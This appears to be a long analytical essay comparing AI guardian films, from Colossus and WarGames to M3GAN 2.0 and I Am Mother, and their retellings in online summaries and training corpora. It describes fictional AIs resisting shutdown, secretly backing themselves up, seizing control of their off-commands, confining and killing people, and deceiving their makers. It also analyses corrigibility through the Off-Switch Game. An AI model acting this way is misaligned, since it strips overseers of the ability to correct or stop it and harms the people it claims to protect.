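The older machines learn quickly, but mostly about mathematics and strategy. Colossus monitors communications through more than 100,000 sensors. Once it is talking to Guardian, it goes from multiplication tables to calculus in under an hour. WOPR plays noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that good players always draw. It then runs through its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them, and gives up control of the missiles.

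WOPR mistakenly believes that someone can win a nuclear war, and it learns otherwise by simulating many of them. More simulations would not correct Ultron's mistake, which is about what makes peace worth having rather than about a fact.

M3GAN and Ultron learn more from people than the Cold War machines did. Film Colossus says the doll learns every second of the day and develops a personality from it, while Ultron starts with a recording of Stark and a history of war. This gives them better material for jokes, insults and lies. But the fear of a machine on a network is not new. *Colossus*, an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, notes that *Colossus: The Forbin Project* appeared only months after computers at UCLA and Stanford made the first link on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

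Colossus wins outright in 1970, which is unusual for an AI film of any period. In Fictionphile's informal count of AI films, the most common outcome is "Threat Averted". If Colossus is an exception, its victory is weak evidence of how Cold War films generally ended, and the defeats of Ultron and M3GAN may not be a change.

### How much of this is a historical shift?

The sample is very small. Leaving out *I, Robot* as the bridge, there are seven films, and in four of them, *The Terminator* and the three recent ones, the machine uses violence to remove people. If a film's date made no difference, all three recent films would fall in that group of four in 4 of the 35 possible selections, or about 11 per cent of the time. If *I, Robot* counts as a recent film, at least three of the four recent films would involve removal in 17 of 70 selections, or about 24 per cent. Even these figures overstate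 the evidence for a change over time, because the films were not drawn at random and make a good comparison partly because Colossus and Ultron are so different.

Skynet is the most damaging case, since it sets out to exterminate humanity in *The Terminator* (1984), a film from the height of the Cold War. It belongs in the comparison because it goes wrong the way a guardian machine does in the template. The soldier says that Skynet came to see all people as a threat, and not only those on the other side. Skynet can also be read as protecting itself rather than people. The University of Adelaide's *The rise of the machines* (2023) discusses it under Asimov's Third Law, which tells robots to protect themselves, and in the 1991 sequel it attacks after its operators try to switch it off. But the 1984 film mentions no such attempt.

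M3GAN has Cold War predecessors too. In "Living Doll", a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone*, a talking doll sides with a girl against her harsh stepfather, causes his death in the family's house, and then warns her mother to be nice to it. M3GAN also protects one child and kills in secret, and these traits may owe more to stories about killer dolls than to anything that has happened since the Cold War ended in 1991.

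Mother also fits the theory less well than the table suggests. It kills off one population but raises another, and it intends to shape how the new people live. It kills to prepare for ruling them, or at least for raising them strictly, and the outcome is closer to a successful handover than to Ultron's destruction.

Surveys of many films mostly don't measure how ruling and killing by machines have changed since the Cold War. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) studied 134 films with robots in them. At most eight (fewer than 6 per cent) dated from before 1980, while 45 came from the last five years. The team chose films largely for their current popularity, so an old film had to be one that people still liked. *Colossus*, which earned little in cinemas, could easily have been left out.

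SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) describes a more balanced sample of Western films from the 1970s to the 2010s. AI endangered a whole society in 15 of them and individuals in 14. Both scales of threat are therefore common, so it is risky to treat M3GAN as typical of recent films and the defence computer Colossus as typical of older ones. The study does report a change in the kind of threat. Physical strength or resilience mattered more in the films of the 1970s to 1990s, which fits the robot in *The Terminator* better than Colossus.

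Portrayals of AI on screen have generally become more positive. For Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), a designer scored the tone of films and television programmes from −2, very negative about AI, to 2, very positive. The average started very low with *Metropolis* in 1927 and tended to rise over the next 90 years. *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, published by The Conversation, finds that the fear never goes away but that positive portrayals have become more common. However, tone is a poor measure of the difference between ruling and killing. One of the chart's high points comes partly from *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, whose robot could destroy the planet.

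*Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) finds that films about rebellious AI tend to show independent, general intelligence and a lot of violence. The films featuring Skynet, Ultron and M3GAN all fit this pattern, although they span nearly four decades. Whether a machine rebels may therefore predict how much it kills better than the film's release year does.

### Rival explanations

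The end of the nuclear stand-off is an obvious explanation for some of the changes, especially in who owns the machine, but it doesn't explain why some machines rule people and others kill them. While two governments kept the peace by threatening each other, audiences could easily understand a film about a computer that took over the threats. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, screenwriters had less reason to start in a president's office. This explains the setting of *Colossus* rather well. But Skynet exterminates people during the stand-off, and VIKI tries to rule them long afterwards. Williamson's robots were already ruling people in 1947, two years before the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb.

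Anxiety about parenting probably explains why M3GAN is a nanny, since the film's director had screens in mind, but it doesn't explain why Mother kills everyone outside the bunker. A parent's fear of being replaced could just as easily produce a film in which the nanny takes over the house and nobody dies. On the surface, this anxiety fits the recent films best because each has an artificial parent or an artificial child, but parents had worried about machines before. In *WarGames*, the password to WOPR is Joshua, the name of its designer's dead son, and the designer has to teach the computer a lesson as he might teach a boy.

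Budget alone doesn't explain why M3GAN stays close to home while Ultron lifts a city. A doll in a suburb suits a budget of 12 million dollars, but a machine that rules the world need not cost much more to film. In 2022 prices, *The Day the Earth Stood Still* cost about 11 million dollars and *Colossus* about 15 million, not counting the borrowed computers. Colossus appears mainly as text on a display, and most of its victims die off screen. Because threats cost little to film, a small budget is no reason to choose killing over threats.

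Studios also have a commercial reason to use machines as villains. As Sci-fi Interfaces points out, an evil AI is an easy choice because it condemns no particular country or ideology. That must appeal to a studio that wants to sell *Age of Ultron* worldwide, and the film's ruined city is in a fictional country. But Colossus and VIKI offend no foreign audience either, so this can't explain why a villain would kill people instead of ruling them.

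Mother's story may partly reflect a trend in science fiction. The Pudding (2024), a site for visual essays, finds that the genre still features threats to human existence but now more often sets them in a dystopian or ruined world. Its example is *Mad Max: Fury Road* (2015), in which a human warlord rules the desert. If ruined worlds became popular across the genre, some guardian machines would appear in them, and a film that begins after an extinction needs someone to have caused it.

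The growth of private technology firms best explains the change of owner. By 2022 viewers could believe that a toy company would build a powerful AI, and they had voice assistants at home to compare it with. This growth also helps explain M3GAN's secrecy, since a company that sells to parents would have to withdraw a doll that openly made demands. It explains less about Mother, whose makers are unknown, and Ultron, which begins with a former arms manufacturer doing work that a defence ministry might once have done. But it does explain why Colossus already had a nuclear arsenal from the government when it made its first demand, while M3GAN, designed as a consumer product, was given no weapons.

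## Yielding control: how the guardians are stopped, replaced or forgiven

By the end of *Colossus*, nobody can overrule the computer, but in the recent films somebody tries to overrule each guardian. A machine *yields control* when it lets the people it protects correct it, shut it down or replace it. Losing a fight doesn't count, and neither does stepping aside when the machine already wanted to. The test is whether the machine stops when people tell it to, even though it thinks they are mistaken.

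### Why M3GAN's off-command failed

At first only Cady could turn M3GAN off. According to The Movie Spoiler, a site that retells film plots, the doll's questions about death unsettled Gemma's colleagues, so Gemma made herself its secondary user and could then turn it off without Cady. The command worked only for people whom M3GAN's software recognised as users, and M3GAN eventually learned to change who was on that list. The primary user was both the person it protected and the person it obeyed, so when M3GAN made itself the primary user, it also gained the right to give the orders.

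A machine devoted to Cady could still have had a good reason to obey a command to shut down. In an invented example, M3GAN thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that staying on will do Cady 10 units of good, and a 10 per cent chance that it has misunderstood something and will do her 40 units of harm. Ignoring the command is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 units on average. If Gemma can tell the two cases apart, she will switch M3GAN off only in the bad one, so obeying her is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 units on average.

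| What M3GAN believes | Ignore the command | Obey it |
|---|---|---|
| It may be wrong, and Gemma judges well | 5 | 9 |
| It may be wrong, but Gemma would also switch it off in half of the good cases | 5 | 4.5 |
| It can't be wrong, and Gemma judges well | 10 | 10 |
| It can't be wrong, and Gemma would switch it off half the time | 10 | 5 |

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to leave its off-switch to someone who knows. That reason weakens as the machine grows more certain or the person less reliable. M3GAN has little reason to defer to Gemma, because it has no doubts about its own judgement and thinks she is an unfit mother, so Gemma needed an off-switch that would work whatever M3GAN believed.

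Cady puts on the gloves that control Bruce, Gemma's old college robot, and uses him to tear M3GAN in half. She then drives a screwdriver into the processor in M3GAN's head. She knows where to aim because Gemma once showed her where Bruce's processor was, a detail TV Tropes lists under "Chekhov's Lecture". SlashFilm's *M3GAN Ending Explained* argues that it is crucial that Bruce can't act by himself, because the family has to defeat M3GAN instead of leaving the job to another clever device.

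### One of Mother's bodies

The end of *I Am Mother* looks much more like a machine giving way. In Green's shooting script, Mother's other robots are cutting through the four pistons that hold the airlock shut. Inside, Daughter, armed with the stranger's gun, argues with Mother over her baby brother and threatens to "pull the plug on all this". When she asks to raise the family herself, Mother answers, "Someday. When you're ready." Daughter wants to do it now. Mother says, "This is not what I wanted for us," but the robots stop cutting when the last piston is nearly severed, and Mother guides the barrel of the gun to its processor.

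That seems to pass the test, because Mother wanted to stay and Daughter wanted it gone. But Looper's *The Ending Of I Am Mother Explained* argues that Daughter is only completing Mother's plan for a better human race, and that the stranger's visit was secretly part of her exam. In Refinery29's more cheerful version (2019), Daughter gives up her freedom for her brother, which proves that she is the human Mother was trying to make and completes the experiment, so Mother can leave.

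Mother probably made use of the stranger once she turned up, rather than planning her visit, and then agreed to hand over the children sooner than it had intended. It pushes a finger into the stranger's wound to find out where other survivors are, and hides a tracking device in her bag. It would hardly have needed to do either if it had been directing her all along. A robot later tells the stranger that someone seems to have been watching out for her, but Mother could have let her live for years without planning her visit.

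Mother gives up only some of its control, however. It has just explained that it is "a single consciousness governing numerous vessels" and that shooting this one will achieve nothing. It keeps the army outside the door, the machines that are preparing the land, and the power to decide who else may live, which it uses on the stranger that night. The script's last image of Mother is a robot sitting by the stranger's fire, "Satisfied". Daughter has no say in the stranger's fate and probably never hears of it.

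Mother therefore agrees to let Daughter bring up the children and may leave her in peace for years, but Mother still rules the Earth.

### Vision's doubts

Ultron never yields control. Vision blocks its access to the internet so that it can't escape, the Avengers destroy its robots, and Vision destroys the last one in a wood. Ultron had ordered Vision's body for itself. *Avengers Age of Ultron Vs Asimov*, a student essay by Calliq, recounts how the Avengers fought over whether to wake Vision, who then declared itself "on the side of life".

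The objectors had a point, since Stark was repeating an experiment that had just gone wrong. Contributors to TV Tropes reply that he does exactly the same thing again and it goes perfectly. They think Ultron turned hostile because it woke with only JARVIS for company. They may be right, but Vision was also partly made from JARVIS, so the two experiments differed in more than who was present. One success after one disaster is also weak evidence that the experiment was safe.

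Vision tells the team that it may be a monster, and adds, "I don't think I'd know if I were one." According to Shmoop, it also admits that there may be no way to make them trust it. This doubt, which M3GAN lacks in the table above, gives a machine a reason to let other people check its judgement. The film then settles the matter with a magical test, which Gemma has no equivalent of in M3GAN. Vision picks up Thor's hammer, which only the worthy can lift, and hands it to him.

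Vision doesn't ask to lead. "Not one of us can do it without the others," it says, in a line collected by Inspirational Movie Quotes. When Ultron tells it in the woods that humans are doomed, Vision agrees but replies that "a thing isn't beautiful because it lasts". This is a good answer to both Ultron and Mother, because Vision accepts their forecast of humanity's end but doesn't think it justifies violence.

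Nobody orders Vision to shut down, so we don't learn whether it would. In *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018), it asks Wanda to destroy the gem in its forehead to keep it from Thanos, although destroying the gem will kill Vision. Vision is willing to die, but on its own judgement and over the objections of its friend Steve Rogers. Sacrificing yourself is different from letting others overrule you, and the sequel to *M3GAN* tends to confuse the two.

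### M3GAN on probation

*M3GAN 2.0* begins two years after the first film. Gemma now campaigns for AI regulation, and a copy of M3GAN has survived in her smart home. AMELIA, a military android built from M3GAN's stolen design, appears to have turned on its owners. M3GAN offers to help stop AMELIA in return for a body. In the transcript at Scraps from the Loft, M3GAN says it lacks "the luxury of free will", because Gemma programmed it to protect someone and it intends to do so.

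Gemma puts M3GAN in Moxie, a small plastic toy robot, with its wireless functions disabled. "Call it probation," she says. The probation lasts one evening. Gemma takes the toy to a billionaire's party to track down AMELIA, who corners her there, and M3GAN asks permission to help. Soon M3GAN is driving the getaway car. It takes the household to a bunker that it has secretly paid for through credit fraud, and says they have no future above ground. Gemma calls the place a prison. When Cady asks who will protect everybody else, M3GAN answers, "They're not my concern." M3GAN is now locking Cady up instead of killing people who might harm her, which brings it closer to the machines that rule.

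Cady asks M3GAN to help because helping is the right thing to do, not because it is programmed to. The team, whom M3GAN is holding captive, then votes on whether to build it a new body, which would make it stronger. Tess argues for the new body, partly because they may never get out otherwise. Gemma votes against it and loses.

The new body comes with a second limit, a "hardwired behavior inhibitor" that stops M3GAN from murdering people. M3GAN accepts it, saying "Yeah. Obviously." Later, surrounded by guards at a conference, it complains that it can't fight back, and its handlers adjust its tactics so that it redirects attacks instead. This is the closest M3GAN comes to accepting correction. It resents the limit but keeps to it, and the hardwired chip may have left it no choice.

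Then AMELIA kidnaps Cady. M3GAN blames the chip, and Gemma replies that she has no use for simulated empathy and needs "the machine that is willing to stop at nothing to protect Cady". The transcript records a click, presumably as Gemma removes the chip. Her demand is very close to "at all costs", Akela Cooper's phrase for the original mandate, even though Gemma has spent two years on television explaining what that mandate led to.

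M3GAN also explains its behaviour in the first film when it apologises to Cole, Gemma's colleague, for strangling him and setting fire to the lab. It says its programming let it count only what related to its primary user, so it couldn't see him or Tess as "consequential". In the calculation for the bully and the teacher, this means that *w*, the weight on harm to others, was zero. M3GAN tells Cole, "I see you," and he thanks it.

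### AMELIA and the perfectly obedient machine

AMELIA has no freedom for most of the film, although it seems to be what M3GAN would be without any limits. Christian, the cybersecurity expert who campaigns alongside Gemma, operates it with a hidden team to frighten governments into giving up AI. He boasts that they supervise every subroutine "to prevent any chance of true autonomy". When AMELIA invites M3GAN at the conference to join it in a world where machines "don't have to be slaves anymore", one of Christian's staff is presumably working the controls.

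So the most obedient machine in the film commits most of the murders, because it yields control completely to a murderer. This is why a guardian should yield to the people it protects, and not just to whoever controls it. Christian also plans to put a chip in Gemma's brain, which he says would leave her as "a version that I can deal with".

AMELIA becomes independent by accident. Cady and Cole try to restore the code it inherited from M3GAN, so that it will pair with Cady and help them escape. It does, briefly and sweetly, until guards damage it. It wakes up with its own aims and tells Cady, "You call it pairing. I call it shackles." With no ward now, it sets off to merge with a much older AI that Christian's group keeps in a vault.

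Gemma has hidden an electromagnetic charge in M3GAN's arm as a precaution. The charge can destroy every electrical device within 300 feet and works without M3GAN's agreement, so it is the kind of off-switch the first film lacked. M3GAN has found out about the charge and decides to carry it to AMELIA. Gemma begs M3GAN to come home instead. M3GAN replies that it is acting "because it's right", which is what Cady had asked of it, and Gemma sets off the charge.

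### Reformed or only useful?

M3GAN's sacrifice is moving, but it is poor evidence of reform, because AMELIA was about to threaten everyone on Earth, including Cady. A guardian that cared only about Cady would have had the same reason to stop AMELIA. To show that M3GAN has changed, the film would need her to do something the old M3GAN would not have done.

M3GAN arguably learns to yield control. It tells Gemma that its biggest mistake was guarding Cady instead of teaching her to look after herself, though Gemma replies that its biggest mistake was "murdering four people and a dog". Later, Christian threatens Cady while M3GAN is sharing Gemma's brain through the implant. M3GAN says that Cady doesn't need their protection, and Cady brings him down with her aikido. M3GAN had once interrupted a therapy session because Cady was crying, and at that point it would never have let her fight an armed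 man.

On the other side, M3GAN suggests using Christian as bait before anyone knows that he is guilty, and it has spied on Gemma for two years. It has also made another copy of itself, which appears on Gemma's computer after the explosion and asks whether she really thought it would go through "all that personal growth" without a backup. Like Mother, M3GAN has given up only a body. Gemma wiped the hard drives after the first film to get rid of it, but it has now twice made sure, without telling her, that she can't.

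Halfway through the film, Gemma decides to get rid of M3GAN once AMELIA is gone, but she never gives the order. If she had given it when Cady was safe and M3GAN was sure Gemma was wrong, we would know much more about whether M3GAN would obey. M3GAN seems to care about more people than it used to, but the film gives little reason to think it would accept being overruled. A machine could easily improve in one of these ways without the other.

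Gemma is convinced anyway. She tells Congress that Christian was right about the need for safer laws, but that people must also teach AI, give it their time and be "better parents", so that machines "might choose to be our ally instead of our enemy". This leaves the choice to the machines. Early in the film she complains that a Senate bill wouldn't force anyone to behave differently, but her own speech doesn't propose a law that would.

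In *M3GAN 2.0*, a post on a BMJ blog, Williams, Kearns and Owens take the speech more seriously. They read the film as a case for coevolution, in which humans and AI influence each other so that both can grow, and they think such films can draw the public into debates about regulation. They also see the inhibitor as an illustration of two principles of medical ethics, beneficence (doing good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm). But the principle that patients may refuse treatment, even when the doctor is sure it would help, fits the story better, because M3GAN breaks it when it shuts four people in a bunker for their own good. They treat the sacrifice as what wins Gemma over, and don't mention the backup.

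Audiences were less easily won over. The sequel took about 39 million dollars, against 182 million for the original, and opened to 10.2 million in North America, about a third of the first film's opening. On Rotten Tomatoes, 57 per cent of its reviews are favourable, compared with 93 per cent for the original, according to Apple TV. The producer Jason Blum admitted that the team had thought they could do anything with M3GAN, including "turn her from a bad guy into a good guy". The sequel also swapped horror for action and opened in summer against *F1*, so its poor results don't show that people don't want reformed guardians. *Terminator 2* (1991), in which a killer robot comes back as a boy's protector, earned far more than the film before it.

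### Baymax and the right to refuse

Baymax, the inflatable nurse in Disney's animated film *Big Hero 6* (2014), is a gentler guardian, built by a student called Tadashi Hamada. It activates when someone cries out in pain. According to the fan retelling at Skyway to Wonderland, it can't deactivate until the patient says he is satisfied with his care, so the patient controls the off-command. M3GAN, by contrast, could take that command away from Cady.

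Tadashi dies in a fire, and his younger brother Hiro inherits the robot Baymax. Hiro builds it armour and a second chip that teaches it karate. Kinolab's *Big Hero 6 (2014)* notes that Baymax worries these go against its original purpose, but learns to fight for Hiro's sake. When Hiro discovers that a professor, Callaghan, is to blame for his brother's death, he removes the healthcare chip and orders Baymax to kill Callaghan. Disney Wiki describes a rampage by "a killing machine", which ends only when Hiro's friends put the chip back.

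Baymax attacked Callaghan because Hiro had removed its mandate to care, not because it had misread that mandate or reasoned its way from care to killing. The robot's healthcare chip holds its basic personality and memories, according to BreezeWiki, so perhaps the attacker wasn't really Baymax, though it certainly obeyed Hiro.

When Hiro tries to take the chip out again, Baymax keeps the slot closed. It asks Hiro whether killing Callaghan would make him feel better, and plays him recordings of Tadashi patiently testing the robot over and over until it works. Hiro gives in. Almost everyone who watches the scene sides with Baymax, even though it has failed to yield control by the definition at the start of this section, because its patient wanted to alter it and it wouldn't let him.

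One reply is that Baymax refuses only to become a weapon. It doesn't hurt Hiro, lie to him or stop him from leaving, and if other robots copied it, the worst result would be robots that did nothing. M3GAN refuses to stop, which leaves people facing a robot that goes on killing. This difference explains most of why we judge the two refusals differently, but we also approve of Baymax's because we already know that the chip is good. If the chip had contained M3GAN's mandate and Hiro had been trying to remove it to save his neighbours, Baymax would have closed the same slot with the same calm confidence, and the result would have been a disaster.

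Near the end, Baymax and Hiro are trapped inside a collapsing portal, and the robot can save him only by staying behind. It tells him that it can't deactivate until he says he is satisfied with his care. Hiro refuses at first, then cries and says it. Baymax waits for Hiro's permission to sacrifice itself, whereas M3GAN overrules Gemma to do so. Baymax also has a sort of backup, the chip Hiro later finds in its detached fist, but the robot returns only because Hiro decides to rebuild it.

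### Where the endings put the blame

Inverse calls Gemma's instruction to M3GAN "ill-advised", and in the apology to Cole the programming is also blamed. But the first film's ending focuses more on Gemma, who has to risk her life for Cady before the two can be a family. *Age of Ultron* also blames Ultron's maker, but then lets him create another machine. Only Vision criticizes the mandate itself, when he denies in the forest scene that humanity has to last to have value. *I Am Mother* ends with the mandate intact and someone new carrying it out.

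The lack of a way to stop the machines explains more of the deaths than is clear from any of these films. Ultron tore JARVIS apart when it suggested a shutdown. Nobody could switch Mother off, and M3GAN decided who could switch it off. Gemma could have survived a badly worded mandate if she had had a switch outside M3GAN's reach and been willing to use it after M3GAN killed the dog. But a switch isn't enough, because AMELIA and Baymax both kill or try to kill while following orders. One worried person should be able to stop a guardian, but no one person should be able to turn it into a weapon, as a grieving boy does with Baymax.

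## What scripts, summaries and reviews keep of the story

A language model pretrained on text learns about M3GAN, Mother and Ultron only from what people have written about them. Some of that writing is older than the films. The Curb, an Australian culture site, hosts two versions of Michael Lloyd Green's screenplay for *I Am Mother*, and ScriptShadow, a screenwriting blog, reviewed the script before the film came out. After a film's release, people add subtitle files, transcripts, plot summaries, fan wikis, catalogues of plot devices, articles that explain the ending, reviews, and essays that use the story to make a point about AI.

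### How film text reaches a training corpus

Subtitles have the best-documented route into training data. In 2020 the research group EleutherAI released the Pile, an open collection of text for training language models, and about 13 of its 825 gigabytes were English subtitles from the site OpenSubtitles. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2024 that this subtitle set covered more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes, and that Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia had all used it. Of the three films, only *Age of Ultron* could be in the set, which is too old to include *I Am Mother* or *M3GAN*.

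Most of the other forms enter training data through web crawls. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly saves copies of billions of web pages, which developers filter to make training corpora. The Allen Institute for AI did this for Olmo 3, a family of models it released with the training data in November 2025. A public page about a popular film has a good chance of being in such a crawl, but that doesn't prove that any particular model learned from it. Some sites block crawlers, and the filters discard much text that looks repetitive or badly written.

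Licences can also affect which accounts of a story end up in training data. The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. Plot summaries on Wikipedia and many fan wikis qualify. TV Tropes forbids commercial use, and most professional reviews are under ordinary copyright, so neither qualifies. If a model were trained only on the Common Pile, its training text would include a good deal about what M3GAN does and much less about what critics thought of the film. Commercial developers have mostly been less strict about licences.

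### Speech without action

A subtitle file records speech and a few sounds. Mother's confession is nearly all speech, so subtitles preserve it well. The killing of the dog is mostly action, so subtitles would presumably keep the doll's imitation of the owner's voice but not the killing itself. Subtitles therefore preserve more of the story when a machine explains itself. Scraps from the Loft's transcript of *M3GAN 2.0* begins with musical notes and a gunshot, and the reader can't tell who fired. The site makes up for this by putting a plot summary above the dialogue, so the reader learns about M3GAN's second backup before anyone has spoken.

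Pages of quotations also lose the order of events. Movie Quotes and More is one of the few sources to quote Gemma's mandate word for word, but the next lines are Cady's, about waking up in a strange house and remembering that her parents are dead, and nothing nearby mentions violence. The page also has a button for tweeting the remark by Gemma's colleague Tess that a spontaneous response is "a curated word salad plucked from a sea of data". The complaint on Movie Mistakes about the outing on which Brandon dies is that the children are gathering chestnuts, which ripen in autumn, although a later scene dates the outing to 30 May.

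### One dog and several explanations

KidzSearch, a reference site for children, has an old copy of an encyclopedia plot summary that many sites reuse. In this version M3GAN, "being designed to self-improve and adapt", starts to act more independently and targets anything it considers a threat to Cady. It kills the neighbour's dog after the dog bites Cady. In newer encyclopedia summaries, the dog's attack also makes M3GAN short-circuit, and the doll becomes more independent afterwards.

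This small edit greatly changes the moral. Every M3GAN the company sells will be dangerous if the design is at fault, but if the cause is a short circuit, this one needs a repair and the story has little to do with mandates. The KidzSearch copy also calls the dog Loue, where other summaries have Dewey, so it isn't entirely reliable on details.

Looper's explanation of the ending summarizes the event as "A dog bites Cady? Kill it." It compares the doll to the paperclip machine and adds that M3GAN thinks it may use violence because humans do. According to TV Tropes, M3GAN makes this argument in the film only after Gemma has found out what it has done, when it tells her that people kill each other for the greater good every day. Looper's commentary places the argument before the first killing, which makes an excuse look like a motive.

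The dog and its owner get little sympathy. A mirror of the fan-written M3GAN Wiki introduces the dog, Dewey, as "obnoxious". TV Tropes gives the owner, Celia, a rude label for victims nobody will miss, on the grounds that she didn't seem at all concerned that her dog had injured a child. The Movie Spoiler's longer retelling does mention that Celia is out in the streets looking for Dewey when she hears a noise from her garage.

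*M3GAN* opens with a toy advertisement whose jingle is about a dog that was somebody's only friend and then got old and died. *M3GAN Disrupts What Kids Need Toys to Do* (2023), an essay on Tor.com, quotes the jingle as an example of "in-your-face loneliness". The essay begins with a boy called Jason, who insisted on being a helicopter. His teacher, Paley, brought him into the group by finding a place for his toy helicopter in the other children's stories. By that standard, a good toy leads a lonely child towards other people, and M3GAN would fail even if the dog Dewey had lived.

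### Three versions of Mother's confession

Green rewrote Mother's confession between the 2016 draft and the 2017 shooting script, both of which are online. In the 2016 draft, Daughter tells Mother that it is just like the robots outside, and Mother answers that it *is* them. It calls the children it killed a "sacrifice". The 2017 script drops that word. When Daughter says that the robots destroyed everything, Mother replies that this was "to give humanity a fresh start". Mother also says that it controls those robots, so it is in effect admitting that it caused the extinction, as it does in the finished film. The later version therefore makes the licence for violence more explicit but removes Mother's most chilling remark about its victims.

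The drafts also differ on whether Mother yields. In the 2016 draft, Daughter shoots before she bargains. She tells Mother to leave her alone, and the damaged robot stammers that it is afraid it can't do that, which is very close to HAL 9000's refusal in *2001*. It never clearly agrees to anything before Daughter fires again. In the 2017 draft, Mother calls off its robots and puts the gun to its own processor. A model's training data could therefore show the guardian machine refusing or appearing to give way, depending on which draft it included.

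When Daughter leaves the stranger, she folds a portrait into a stag in the 2016 draft, a mouse in the 2017 script and, according to Looper, a dog in the film. The Looper article uses the dog to develop a theory that the stranger has been Mother's pet all along, which nobody could have got from either script.

The table compares how six texts present the two events. In the script rows, "absent" means only that the confession scene is missing; Mother states its mandate elsewhere.

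| Event and text | Mandate | Machine's reasons | Victims' side | Human error | Condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, Looper | Protect Cady from anything harmful | Humans use violence too | Absent | Gemma wanted a substitute parent | A doll turned evil |
| Dog, TV Tropes | Protect Cady from physical and emotional harm | Works death into its model of protection | Little sympathy for the owner | Gemma gave the doll no moral compass | A villain |
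| Confession, Green's 2016 draft | Absent | Human failure was inevitable; Mother would have been alone | Daughter speaks for the dead | Absent | Daughter accuses and shoots |
| Confession, Green's 2017 script | Absent | The same, plus a fresh start | Daughter speaks for the dead | Absent | Daughter accuses, then shoots with Mother's consent |
| Confession, TV Tropes | Care for humans | People would destroy themselves; Mother would be alone | Some sympathy for the stranger | Utilitarian programming | "Pretty evil" |
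| Confession, Looper | Absent | "Twisted logic" | The stranger was a pet | Absent | "A madwoman of a machine" |

Looper's article on *M3GAN* includes the doll's task and its reasoning. Looper's article on *I Am Mother* runs to well over a thousand words but mentions no mandate and no argument about human self-destruction. It presents Mother as a mad machine that wants to remake the human race to suit itself. A reader would learn that the machine lied and killed, but not that it thought it was looking after anyone.

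### Is brevity to blame?

Blurbs are the shortest texts available, but they mostly do not reduce these stories to the formula that the machine kills because it was programmed to protect.

Rotten Tomatoes' synopsis of *M3GAN* lists the doll's roles as friend, teacher, playmate and protector, and refers to "unimaginable consequences". In Kinolab's blurb, the programming "works too well" and the doll becomes overprotective. Neither mentions a death. Apple TV's blurb comes closer to describing a protector that kills, with a doll that turns violent and "does anything to protect the girl", although its original job there is to be a best friend. The government agency Screen Australia summarises *I Am Mother* as the story of a girl, a robot designed to repopulate the earth and a stranger with alarming news.

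The Ultron blurbs are blunter. In Disney+'s *Marvel Studios' Avengers*, Ultron vows to achieve "world peace" by mass extinction, so the blurb includes both the protective goal and the killing meant to achieve it. Apple TV's version mentions a peacekeeping program and a machine bent on human extinction, but the only link between them is that things "go terribly awry".

Of these six blurbs, three leave out the killing and only one clearly presents it as a way of doing the machine's job. Six blurbs are too few to generalize from, but the pattern has a simple explanation: a blurb has to sell the film without spoiling it. Screen Australia's writer hides Mother's crime because it is a twist, while Ultron's threat is the film's main selling point.

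The formula appears more reliably in texts written to explain something. Film Colossus has to leave out Cady's grief and Skynet's missiles to show that both machines reason their way from protection to violence. TV Tropes has to leave out similar details to fit Mother under a general label. A comparison keeps only what the cases share, which in guardian stories is the mandate and the killing. The human error can also be lost, although it doesn't take long to mention, since Pearce and Sorg fit poor instructions and a stabbing into seven words.

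Two reviews of *M3GAN* discuss how people respond to the doll. Rife (2023), in *M3GAN movie review*, calls a scene in which nobody gets hurt the film's quintessential moment. A teacher greets two girls in the back of a car, and when one of them, M3GAN, turns her head with a whirr, the teacher jumps back and swears. Rife thinks this is the sensible response, and that it takes conditioning, or advertising, to make us love the doll. In *Strange Horizons*, Seanor argues that the film avoids the usual conventions about humanlike AI, and that the discomfort comes from having to treat M3GAN as a person and an object at once, as people increasingly do with digital services.

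The Conversation's review is mainly about childhood trauma. It compares *M3GAN* with *Hatching*, a Finnish horror film in which a neglected girl's protector is a half-bird, half-human creature that hatches from an egg. Nobody programmed the creature, yet it becomes just as desperately protective, so audiences can recognise this story without any AI in it. The review also has M3GAN "exceed her programming", meaning that she escapes her instructions. Kinolab's blurb sounds similar but describes programming that works too well, meaning that she follows them.

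According to The Conversation, many people online admire M3GAN for disregarding family values. Eden objects to readings of M3GAN as a gay icon, a feminist figure or our collective fear of AI. A language model that learned about M3GAN mainly from fans might associate the doll with dancing and good one-liners.

### Whose extinction?

Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* quotes Ultron as saying of the whole human race, "there's only one path to peace: your extinction." In the film, the path is "the Avengers' extinction", which is the wording at the top of TV Tropes' page.

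Popular Science's wording matches the trailer. In July 2014, nine months before the film came out, Marvel showed footage at Comic-Con in which Ultron tells the party guests that the only path to peace is "Your extinction". MovieViral (2014) quoted the line accurately, but its headline described it as the extinction of humanity. After an extended trailer came out in November, Bam Smack Pow's *Extended Avengers* (2014) interpreted the same words as a threat to the Avengers. The mistake is easy to make because "your" can refer to one listener, a team or a species.

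The trailer, as transcribed by the entertainment site Access, also leaves out a sentence. In the film, after mentioning the Avengers' fear of change and before saying "There's only one path to peace," Ultron asks how humanity is saved "if it's not allowed to evolve". Ultron is unlikely to be announcing humanity's extinction two sentences after asking how to save it. According to Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki, Ultron has a chance to kill Helen Cho during the fight that follows and "mysteriously" spares her. This is less mysterious if Ultron means to kill only the Avengers, although it also needs Cho later.

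Popular Science uses the line to illustrate what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI satisfies its goal in a way that violates its makers' intentions. An AI told to make someone smile might paralyse the person's face into a grin. Killing all humans to end war fits the definition because it would end war. Killing six Avengers would not, and a machine that planned to do so would be mistaken about who causes wars, which better information might correct. A machine that has found a perverse way to satisfy its goal has no such mistake to correct, because it has succeeded by its own measure.

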